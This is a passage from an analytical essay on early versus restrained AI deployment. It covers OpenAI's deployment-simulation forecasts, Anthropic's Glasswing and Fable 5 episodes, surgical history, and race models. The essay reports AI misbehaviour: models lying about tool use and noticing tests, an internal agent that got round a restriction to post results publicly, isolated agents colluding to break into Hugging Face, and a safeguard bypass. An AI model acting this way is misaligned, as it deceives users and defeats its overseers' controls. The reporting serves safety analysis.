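1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, and remove details that identify the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
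3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
6. If the company releases the model, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying to users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed part of the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for the other releases in hindsight.

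Among problems whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time. The usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher. Most were within a factor of two to five of the truth, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

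A much simpler forecast, that every problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did about as well overall as simulation. It was often right because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Simulation was closer for eight of the 11 problems whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Simulation is still useful, because a developer most needs a warning when a problem's rate is about to change.

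Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI's researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they later simulated that release, their automated search found calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common problem, and the researchers already knew about it.

Simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. The researchers showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with at most about 14% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones.

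In traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing it in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, forecasts from these replays should be more trustworthy than standard test results.

### The weakness with tools

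The method works worst when a model uses tools. An AI agent working on a program may read files, run commands and send requests to other computers hundreds of times. To replay its session with a new model, a developer has to recreate what each tool would have returned. Letting the new model act on live systems would avoid this problem but could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

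Differences between the replay and the real service also caused the largest errors for GPT-5.4. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that much of the mismatch arose because they generated replies on a different system from the one that serves users, a problem they have since corrected.

The researchers used another language model to generate simulated tool responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a language model as a judge to pick the real continuation from a pair of one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time.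 With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation.

A replayed session can look realistic and still give a poor forecast of how often a model will misbehave. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions did produce rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. Forecasting a new model is harder because it may take a completely different approach to a task and need responses that nobody recorded.

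### Why simulation supports both sides

Simulation supports the case for early deployment because a company needs users before it has conversations to replay. But it also supports the case against deploying the newest model early, because the company can keep an older model in public use and test each new one on the older model's conversations to learn how the new model would treat ordinary users.

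Fairly old conversations also seem to be useful for forecasting how models will behave. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that researchers collected in 2023 and 2024 from volunteers using much older models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Forecasts from public data are much less accurate than those from private data, but they give outsiders, and developers with few users, a rough forecast without any release of their own. The result also suggests that a developer that delayed its releases by a few months would not suddenly lose its ability to learn.

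Some lessons will still be missing from old conversations, because people ask a more capable model for new things. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The method also examines one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a user and a model influence each other over several weeks.

Rare disasters are another gap. If a failure occurs once in every ten million conversations, a simulation with one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it:

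1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

A public release would eventually reveal such a failure, but only after it had happened to someone, so the chance to discover a catastrophic failure is a poor reason to release a model.

### Claude Mythos and the defenders

Replayed conversations also cannot show how the rest of the world will respond to a new ability. Anthropic learned something about this from its limited deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, which it called Project Glasswing. The main dates in 2026 were:

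| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces limited deployment to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and partners can move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
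| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide; some US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three levels of access for security professionals |

Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that similar abilities would soon spread to other developers, perhaps including careless ones, and that defenders needed a head start. The company promised to report within 90 days what it had learned.

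After about six weeks, Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The main lesson was that finding flaws had become easy but fixing them had not. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers. They had fixed 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

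This early count of fixes may be too low, and many of the flaws were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before publication. But the backlog had not cleared by November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

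But the ledger leaves out much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can check only the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects, not those that partners such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. In general, when deployment is limited, few people can check what the developer says it learned.

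Still, limited deployment to about 50 organisations was enough to show that fixing flaws would be the bottleneck. A public release would have shown this too, but it would also have given attackers the same model while tens of thousands of flaws were still unfixed. AI Futures Notes guessed that limited deployment misses most of the benefits of public release. That guess looks too pessimistic here, although the experience of large companies with security teams doesn't show how a small business would cope.

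The deployment was also less limited than Anthropic intended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. One security executive thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

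### What the partners could not teach

Anthropic's partners wanted to find flaws in their own software, so they had little reason to attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore learned little from the limited deployment about how to stop the public from misusing such a model. It planned to work on that separately by trying new safeguards on a weaker public model, which was sensible because mistakes there would matter less.

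Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its safeguards. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

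The method turned out to be minor, since every model that Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Public users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and the version they got back was slightly less convenient to use.

This lesson probably did not require a public release. Amazon was already a partner in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic could have given Amazon's researchers the public version, with all its safeguards, a few weeks earlier. Although the Amazon case is not an example, public use may yet reveal serious attacks that paid testers would not find, because some criminals will spend months on a method that makes them money.

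### Harm before any release

OpenAI learned its most useful lessons about long-running agents from its own staff's use of them. One model, which the company later paused, kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share some results only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way around the barrier to outside access and posted them on a public website.

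The results were harmless, and other people improved on them before OpenAI could take the post down. But the episode shows that internal use can affect outsiders. OpenAI later replayed some of the earlier incidents with a new monitor that reviewed the model's work from start to finish. The monitor caught much more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be low-severity.

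OpenAI learned all of this without a public release.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents did far more harm when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

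OpenAI had not released the agents to anyone, yet an outside company suffered the early losses. Narrower use is therefore safer than public release only if the developer can contain the model. This also applies to testing, because evaluating a model's hacking ability requires giving it a chance to hack something.

### Which lessons carry over

Lessons from a deployment can help justify it only if they apply to later models. Lessons about users seem to carry over well. Williams and colleagues could forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2 partly because users kept asking for similar things. Using conversations with GPT-5.4 instead would have removed only a small part of the largest forecasting errors.

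Safeguards built for one model can also help with later ones. OpenAI built classifiers to detect banned content when people used GPT-3, then used them to filter such content out of the training data for later models. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 extended those it had been running on earlier models. Classifiers can be reused this way because they detect kinds of requests or answers, which change less than the models do.

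Knowledge of how a particular model fails goes out of date sooner. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two closely related models, 11 of the 20 rates of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model also suggests that such knowledge may not carry over. Past experience is therefore likely to help a developer least when a new model works in a new way, which is also when the developer most needs help.

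Harmful lessons can also carry over. People publish the AI answers they like, developers collect text from the internet, and the next model learns from those answers. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues studied this process with a small language model in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). They gave it three kinds of puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, with 1,000 of each kind, and used a program to keep only the correct solutions. They trained the next version on those solutions and repeated this five times. The last version solved about three times as many puzzles as the original for two of the kinds and five times as many for the third.

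They also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and let *r* be 1 if people keep the answer and 0 if they discard it. Training on the kept answers changes the model in the direction:

Σ *r* ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the probability fastest. A standard reinforcement learning method moves the model in the same direction when *r* is the reward. People who share an answer are therefore rewarding the model for it, although nobody chose that reward or checked whether it conflicts with safety training.

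Suppose that half of a model's answers are flattering, and that people keep 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others. If each new model copies the mix of answers that people kept, the share of flattering answers rises to 60%, then 69%, and reaches 88% after five versions. In practice, developers also train on other material and can correct for flattery, so the effect should be weaker. Corrêa and colleagues measured only improvements in planning and inferred the danger to safety. But GPT-4o had a similar problem with flattery when OpenAI deliberately trained it on users' ratings.

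It is important for developers to decide what to learn from deployment. Studying a sample of conversations for signs of harm can make the next model safer. But training that model on whatever people liked may make it worse, and a wider release would supply more data on what people like.

The table gives the answers for each episode. The last column is a judgement, because no developer has run the same model both ways.

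| Episode | Kind of use | Main lesson | Known cost | Could narrower use have taught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Codex, 2020–22 | Outside developers, at first from a waiting list | Common misuse differed from what OpenAI had feared | Spam and abusive content, amount unpublished | Partly, but only with strangers among the users |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Public | Users' ratings can reward flattery | Several days of bad advice on a service with 500 million weekly users | Yes, if OpenAI had looked for flattery in its trial |
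| Deployment simulation, 2025–26 | Replay of past public use | Old conversations can predict common failures | No new public exposure, but requires users' data | Partly; older public conversations give rougher forecasts |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited | Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them | Unauthorised access and overloaded maintainers | Limited use did teach it |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Public | A minor way round the safeguards | 19 days without the model, then more false alarms | Probably, by giving partners the public version first |
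| Long-running model, 2026 | Internal | Persistent agents get round restrictions | An unauthorised public post | Internal use did teach it |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Evaluation only | Isolation of the agents had failed | A break-in at an outside company | No release was involved; safer tests of the isolation might have |

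## Whether restraint leaves the field to less careful developers

Even if a developer could learn all it needed from its own staff and partners, it might still have a reason to release models early. If it held back, customers, researchers and influence over policy might go to less careful rivals. This fifth premise of the argument for early deployment is hard to test because it depends on what other developers would have done.

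### The race to the top

Dario Amodei makes the strongest case for careful developers staying at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract talented people, so rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. Its detailed analyses of risk also help the public and governments oversee AI.

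Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible, because few people can do this work and companies compete hard for them. But in this account Amodei calls the practice only "X", and outsiders would need real cases to judge how often rivals have changed what they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but thinks it could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about it.

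Amodei also admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards higher standards and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

According to Amodei, the strategy still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, a careful company that fell to second place would lose only some of its influence.

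In the essay, Amodei also rejects something close to the fifth premise. He writes that he does not mean a race to finish safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe kind. In his view, a company should influence its rivals by example, and it can set one by holding back a model that isn't ready. His argument gives a careful company a good reason to stay near the front, but it doesn't establish how early the company should release each model.

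### Who learned keyhole surgery first

When keyhole gallbladder removal reached the United States in the late 1980s, many of the most respected hospitals held back. *Laparoscopic and Robot-Assisted Hepatic Surgery*, a historical review, reports that some major university centres prohibited keyhole surgery, and dates the first keyhole gallbladder removal at an American university centre to November 1989. Eddie Joe Reddick and Douglas Olsen, two surgeons in Nashville, had done one in September 1988.

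Tang's doctoral thesis, *Technological Change in "Ordinary Medicine"* (2020), traces how the operation spread. In April 1989 the French professor Jacques Périssat wanted to present a video of it to an American society of endoscopic surgeons. The society rejected his proposal but gave him a booth on the trade floor, where surgeons crowded round to watch. That October, Reddick and Olsen showed their own videos at instrument manufacturers' booths during another meeting. Olsen recalled people getting out their chequebooks to reserve places on a training course.

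The courses lasted between one and three days. In Nashville, surgeons paid $3,000 for two days of lectures and practice on pigs. By February 1990 Reddick claimed to have trained more than 500 surgeons. He and another pioneer, William Saye, then set up a training centre in Georgia with the help of US Surgical, an instrument manufacturer. The centre trained more than 1,300 doctors between June and December. US Surgical's sales staff recruited doctors for the course, and the company paid for any empty places.

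Some of this training made the operation look easier than it was. Olsen recalled that with the early instruments, for every surgical clip that fired properly, four or five shot across the patient's abdomen. He and his colleagues cut these failures from their videos. Tang cites a survey of surgeons who took up the operation by the end of March 1990. Before their first case, 35% had never assisted a more experienced colleague, and 58% did that case without a more experienced surgeon assisting them.

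Surgeons hurried partly because they were losing patients. One surgeon in Ozark, Alabama, spent months on waiting lists for a course and instruments, and by the time he did his first case, some of his patients had gone to a hospital in a nearby town. In Wichita, Kansas, one hospital began offering the operation in February 1990, and the city's other three major hospitals followed within three months.

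By early 1992, 81% of American general surgeons had adopted the operation, according to *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995), a national survey. Surgeons adopted it earlier if they worked in competitive markets or were paid for each operation. But more than three quarters also said that better results for patients were a very important reason for adopting it. They may well have been sincere, though Anwar and Pappas (2026), in *A History of Cholecystectomy*, point out that there was little evidence at the time that the new method was better.

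### New York's rule

University surgeons tried to regain control fairly quickly. In September 1989 George Berci, of Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, called a meeting whose attendees designed a standard three-day course. The endoscopic surgeons' society planned to train a small group of academic surgeons, who would then train everyone else. But these courses soon had long waiting lists, and surgeons who had just learned the operation set up their own courses.

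In May 1990 the society issued guidelines on the training a hospital should require. Hospitals did not have to follow them and had financial reasons not to. The doctors on a hospital's approval committee often wanted to do the operation themselves or worked closely with someone who did.

New York State eventually intervened. Its health department first became alarmed after seven unusual and severe complications, according to *Complications after Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bernard and Hartman, 1993). Between autumn 1990 and March 1992, the state's hospitals reported 128 incidents, including six deaths. In one case, a surgeon who had learned the method at a one-day seminar punctured a woman's aorta, and she bled to death.

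On 12 June 1992, New York State told hospitals to approve surgeons for the operation only after they had assisted in at least five cases and performed at least ten more under supervision. Tang writes that the state had never before regulated who could perform a particular operation. The society's president called the rule a "wake-up call", and the society tightened its own guidelines that October. But if New York's surgeons were like those in the rest of the country, about four in five had already taken up the operation.

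### Earlier leaders or training for everyone

This history partly supports the fifth premise. Cautious surgeons held back, while less cautious ones gained the expertise and taught it to others. Périssat, for example, turned down the first requests for training because he thought surgeons needed a long education in basic keyhole technique. Surgeons went to Nashville instead, and the endoscopic society even planned to send some of its own board members there to train.

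It is less clear that patients would have been safer if leading hospitals had started sooner. Surgeons at those hospitals would also have had to learn on patients. Gibbs and Auerbach report that in Moore and Bennett's study of 55 surgeons, the speed of learning was not significantly related to the kind of hospital they worked in. Community surgeons would still have wanted to keep their patients, and seeing a famous hospital offer the operation would probably have hurried them, which is the kind of acceleration Amodei admits to.

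The evidence for training is better. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study of 16 surgeons, eight of whom did ten supervised operations while the other eight had only two observed training sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group reported major complications in 0.5% of operations and the second group in 2%. In an American study of urologists who had attended a two-day course in keyhole surgery, those who sought no further training were three times as likely to have had at least one complication. In both studies, surgeons reported their own results. The urologists also chose whether to train further, and the more careful ones may have been those who did.

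A national rule like New York's would have slowed the spread of the operation, because very few surgeons could supervise others at first. Suppose that 20 surgeons know the operation, that each can supervise four newcomers a year, and that every newcomer can supervise others from the following year. The number of trained surgeons then multiplies by five each year, rising from 20 to 12,500 in four years. If leading hospitals had trained 100 surgeons before the rush began, the country would have reached 12,500 one year earlier.

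So early adoption by leading hospitals would have helped most by supplying supervisors, and only if a rule had made other surgeons wait for one. Without that rule, most would have taken whichever course had a free place. Introducing the rule in 1989 would probably have prevented more harm than earlier adoption by leading hospitals, although patients who had to wait for a trained surgeon would have had open surgery and a slower recovery, or lived with their gallstones for longer.

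No AI company can impose a rule of restraint on its rivals, but a careful company's experience can help a government write one. That is a good reason for the company to gain some experience and share it. It can gain much of that experience through limited deployment.

### Whether expertise moves

The fifth premise also depends on expertise staying with the developer that gains it first. If a careful developer could easily hire people who had learned from a rival's releases, or read about what they had learned, it would lose little by waiting.

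Some expertise does stay where people gained it. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006). A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with more operations there, but operations at other hospitals did not help as much. Part of what these surgeons had learned probably depended on a particular team and its equipment. Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson's study of slow and fast heart surgery teams suggests the same.

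Some AI expertise probably spreads easily between companies, while some does not. Other companies can easily copy a published method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A team's experience in monitoring millions of conversations and responding to incidents is much harder to pass on, because it depends on the company's own software, records and working relationships. An engineer who moves to a rival takes some of this knowledge but not the records.

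Amodei's race to the top and the fifth premise are hard to combine in a case for early release, because they are strongest under opposite assumptions about how easily safety practices spread between companies. The race to the top works best if practices spread easily, but then a careful developer can hold back and catch up later, and even a careless leader can learn to be safer. The fifth premise is strongest if safety expertise stays with the company that gained it, but then a careful leader has less to offer everyone else. Both can be partly true, since some practices spread more easily than others, but a company that uses both arguments should say which practices each one relies on.

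### How release passes on ability

A model's abilities can spread much faster than the expertise needed to make it safe, because of distillation. A rival can distil a hosted model without ever seeing its weights:

1. It writes a large number of requests, perhaps concentrating on a skill its own model lacks, such as fixing faults in programs.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers.
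3. It discards refusals and any answers that it can tell are wrong.
4. It trains its own model to make the remaining answers more likely.

If *x* is a request and *y* is the stronger model's answer to it, the last step adjusts the weaker model to increase the total of:

log P(*y* | *x*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the weaker model would give that answer. A rival still needs a reasonably good model to start with, and copying answers does not always reproduce the skill behind them. But learning from worked solutions is usually much easier than discovering them.

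The rival gets little of the developer's safety work this way. It can't see from the model's answers how the developer's classifiers work. It can throw away examples of the model refusing, and it learns nothing about how the developer investigates incidents. The two-day surgical courses similarly taught surgeons how to do the operation without the practice they needed to do it safely.

Whether early release protects a lead or shortens it depends on how much rivals learn from the release and how much progress the developer would lose by waiting. Suppose a careful developer is nine months ahead. If it holds a model back for three months, it loses revenue and perhaps one month of progress, so its lead falls to eight months. If it releases the model at once and rivals gain two months by distilling it, its lead falls to seven. With other figures, immediate release would preserve more of the lead.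 Anyone who appeals to the fifth premise needs to estimate both effects.

Delaying one model only postpones distillation, because rivals can start copying the model once it is public. But if a developer delays every model by three months, rivals are always learning from a model three months older than they otherwise would. Limited deployment also helps, since a developer can watch 50 known partners for suspicious requests more easily than millions of strangers. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 are a further defence, though a rival can make its requests harder to spot by spreading them over many accounts.

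### Why a smaller lead means less caution

A lead matters for safety because it gives the leader time to be careful. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus care. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the winner's level of care.

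Let *s* be the leader's care and Δ its advantage in ability over the runner-up. The runner-up counts its own safe victory as worth 1 and a disaster as worth 0. It counts a safe victory by the leader as worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. If both teams know each other's abilities, the runner-up can overtake only by reducing its care to just below *s* − Δ. Its prospects are then worth about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It will stay behind as long as:

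*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore take care only up to Δ ÷ *e* without risking its lead. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader's advantage is 0.4, it can set its care at 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If distillation halves the advantage to 0.2, the limit on care falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. These numbers are invented and far too high to be forecasts, but they illustrate how strongly caution can depend on the size of the lead.

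Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also conclude that the danger can increase with extra teams, greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about how capable each team is. A public release gives rivals this information. It also informs the public and governments, whom the model leaves out, so the finding is not a strong argument for secrecy.

The model supports part of the fifth premise, because it makes a careful developer's lead valuable. But the lead improves safety only if the developer uses it to proceed more cautiously. A company that releases every system as early as possible to stay ahead, and never uses its lead this way, would be no safer than a company with no lead.

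### How likely a change of leader has to be

Even if restraint might put a less careful developer in front, it could still be the better choice. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 4% if a careful developer leads by deploying early, 2% if it leads while holding back, and 10% if a less careful developer leads. Let *q* be the chance that restraint changes the leader. The total risk under restraint is:

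2% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q* = 2% + 8% × *q*

This is higher than 4% only if *q* is more than 25%. The careful developer should therefore hold back unless it thinks there is more than a one in four chance of losing the lead by doing so.

The result depends a great deal on the figures, as the following changes show:

| Assumption | Chance of changing the leader above which restraint is worse |
|---|---|
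| The original example | 25% |
| A less careful leader brings a 30% risk instead of 10% | 7% |
| A less careful leader brings a 5% risk | 67% |
| Holding back reduces the careful developer's risk only to 3.5% | 8% |
| Early deployment itself has a 20% chance of losing the lead | 40% |

A developer that deploys early might still lose its lead through distillation or bad luck. The last row includes this possibility, which raises the total risk of early deployment from 4% to 5.2%. People often leave it out when they compare early deployment with restraint, because they assume the developer is certain to keep its lead.

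The case for early release also depends heavily on how much less careful the rivals are. A company's staff are poorly placed to judge this, because they know their own precautions in detail and see little of anyone else's. They also have money and pride at stake. If they overestimate the difference, they will think that even a small chance of losing the lead justifies an early release.

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may find restraint harder to justify. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. He argues that stopping alone would be a bad bet for such a company. That follows if stopping is sure to hand the lead to someone else, but a company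 that only delays may well keep its lead. A delay that reduced the company's own risk from 20% to 18% would be worthwhile as long as the company had less than about a 9% chance of losing the lead as a result.

The example overstates how much it matters which company leads, because it treats leadership as all or nothing. Several companies may have models capable of causing a catastrophe at about the same time, so a careful leader doesn't remove the danger from the others. A careful company in second place can also influence the rest, as Amodei says.

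### American companies and Chinese models

Customers do move to other developers' models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

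This supports the fifth premise less than it first appears to. The companies had American alternatives but chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Releasing a powerful hosted model a few months earlier would not make it cheap or let customers change its weights. To win these customers back, an American developer would have to cut its prices or publish its weights, which is a different policy from early release and has its own dangers.

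Chinese developers may also learn less from these customers than they would from users of a hosted model. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer doesn't normally see the conversations. It gains reputation and influence, and outside programmers may share improvements, but it doesn't get records like those OpenAI used to study misuse of GPT-3. If the fifth premise is about safety expertise, a rival therefore gains less of it when companies download its model than when they use a hosted one.

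The length of a delay also matters, because the fifth premise is a much more convincing objection to long delays than to short ones. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all the leading American companies held back their new models for two months, their existing public models would probably still be better than the Chinese ones. After a delay of a year or more, the best public model might well be Chinese, and its weights might be free to download.

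### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November tests the premise more directly, but news reports disagreed about what the company had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to a model's release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the headline mentions release but the article describes a delay to training. Amodei's essay settles the matter, because it describes three separate decisions:

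| What Anthropic held back | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

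The six-week delay therefore applies to training. Anthropic also paused releases, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but that pause has no fixed length. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could use up nearly half the lead. Against Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter. These are upper limits, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. Another commenter on LessWrong suspected that the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later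 stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would barely slow Anthropic, but it would be a poor example for rivals to follow.

Investors did not seem worried that the delay would lose Anthropic its place among the leaders. Nolan reports that the company's shares, first listed earlier that month, rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, and there had been rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

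There are also signs that leading the field can drive away some of the people a careful company hopes to attract. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the announcement, and some argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and one of the speakers was a former employee who had resigned over safety. Many others still want to work there, so Amodei may be right about recruitment overall. But the people a company loses this way may be the ones most likely to argue for caution.

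Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, including several of its most senior leaders in that area, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This may slow the company more than the six weeks do, and it is harder to reverse. If Amodei's strategy is right, rivals will feel some pressure to do the same. If they instead use the time to overtake Anthropic, that would be good evidence for the fifth premise. It was too early to tell in early December, though Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model one day before Amodei's essay appeared.

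## Staged evaluation of new operations and new AI models

A developer worried about its rivals can let a few people use a model early and give more people access only when the evidence from the first group is good enough. The developer still gains experience this way, without holding the model back entirely, and far fewer people bear the early losses than if it released the model to everyone.

If a model has a hidden fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000, releasing it to 100 million people at once could harm about 10,000 of them before the developer reacts. If the developer starts with 30,000 people, it should expect about three cases and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 200 people, that chance would be only 2%. Each stage therefore has to include enough people, and last long enough, for the kind of harm that matters to appear.

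### IDEAL stage by stage

Surgeons developed their version of this approach, IDEAL, after a long argument about the quality of their research. In 1996 a commentary in The Lancet compared surgical research to comic opera. Surgeons replied angrily that they faced special problems. *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL*, an Oxford-led review by McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues, reports that later work partly supported them. One such problem is that surgeons keep changing a new operation while they work out how to do it. A randomised trial that started with the first patient might test a version that surgeons had abandoned by the time the trial ended.

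Researchers designed the framework at a series of meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019), in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*, revised it and set out what should happen at each stage:

| Stage | Main question | Who operates | Patients | Usual study | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
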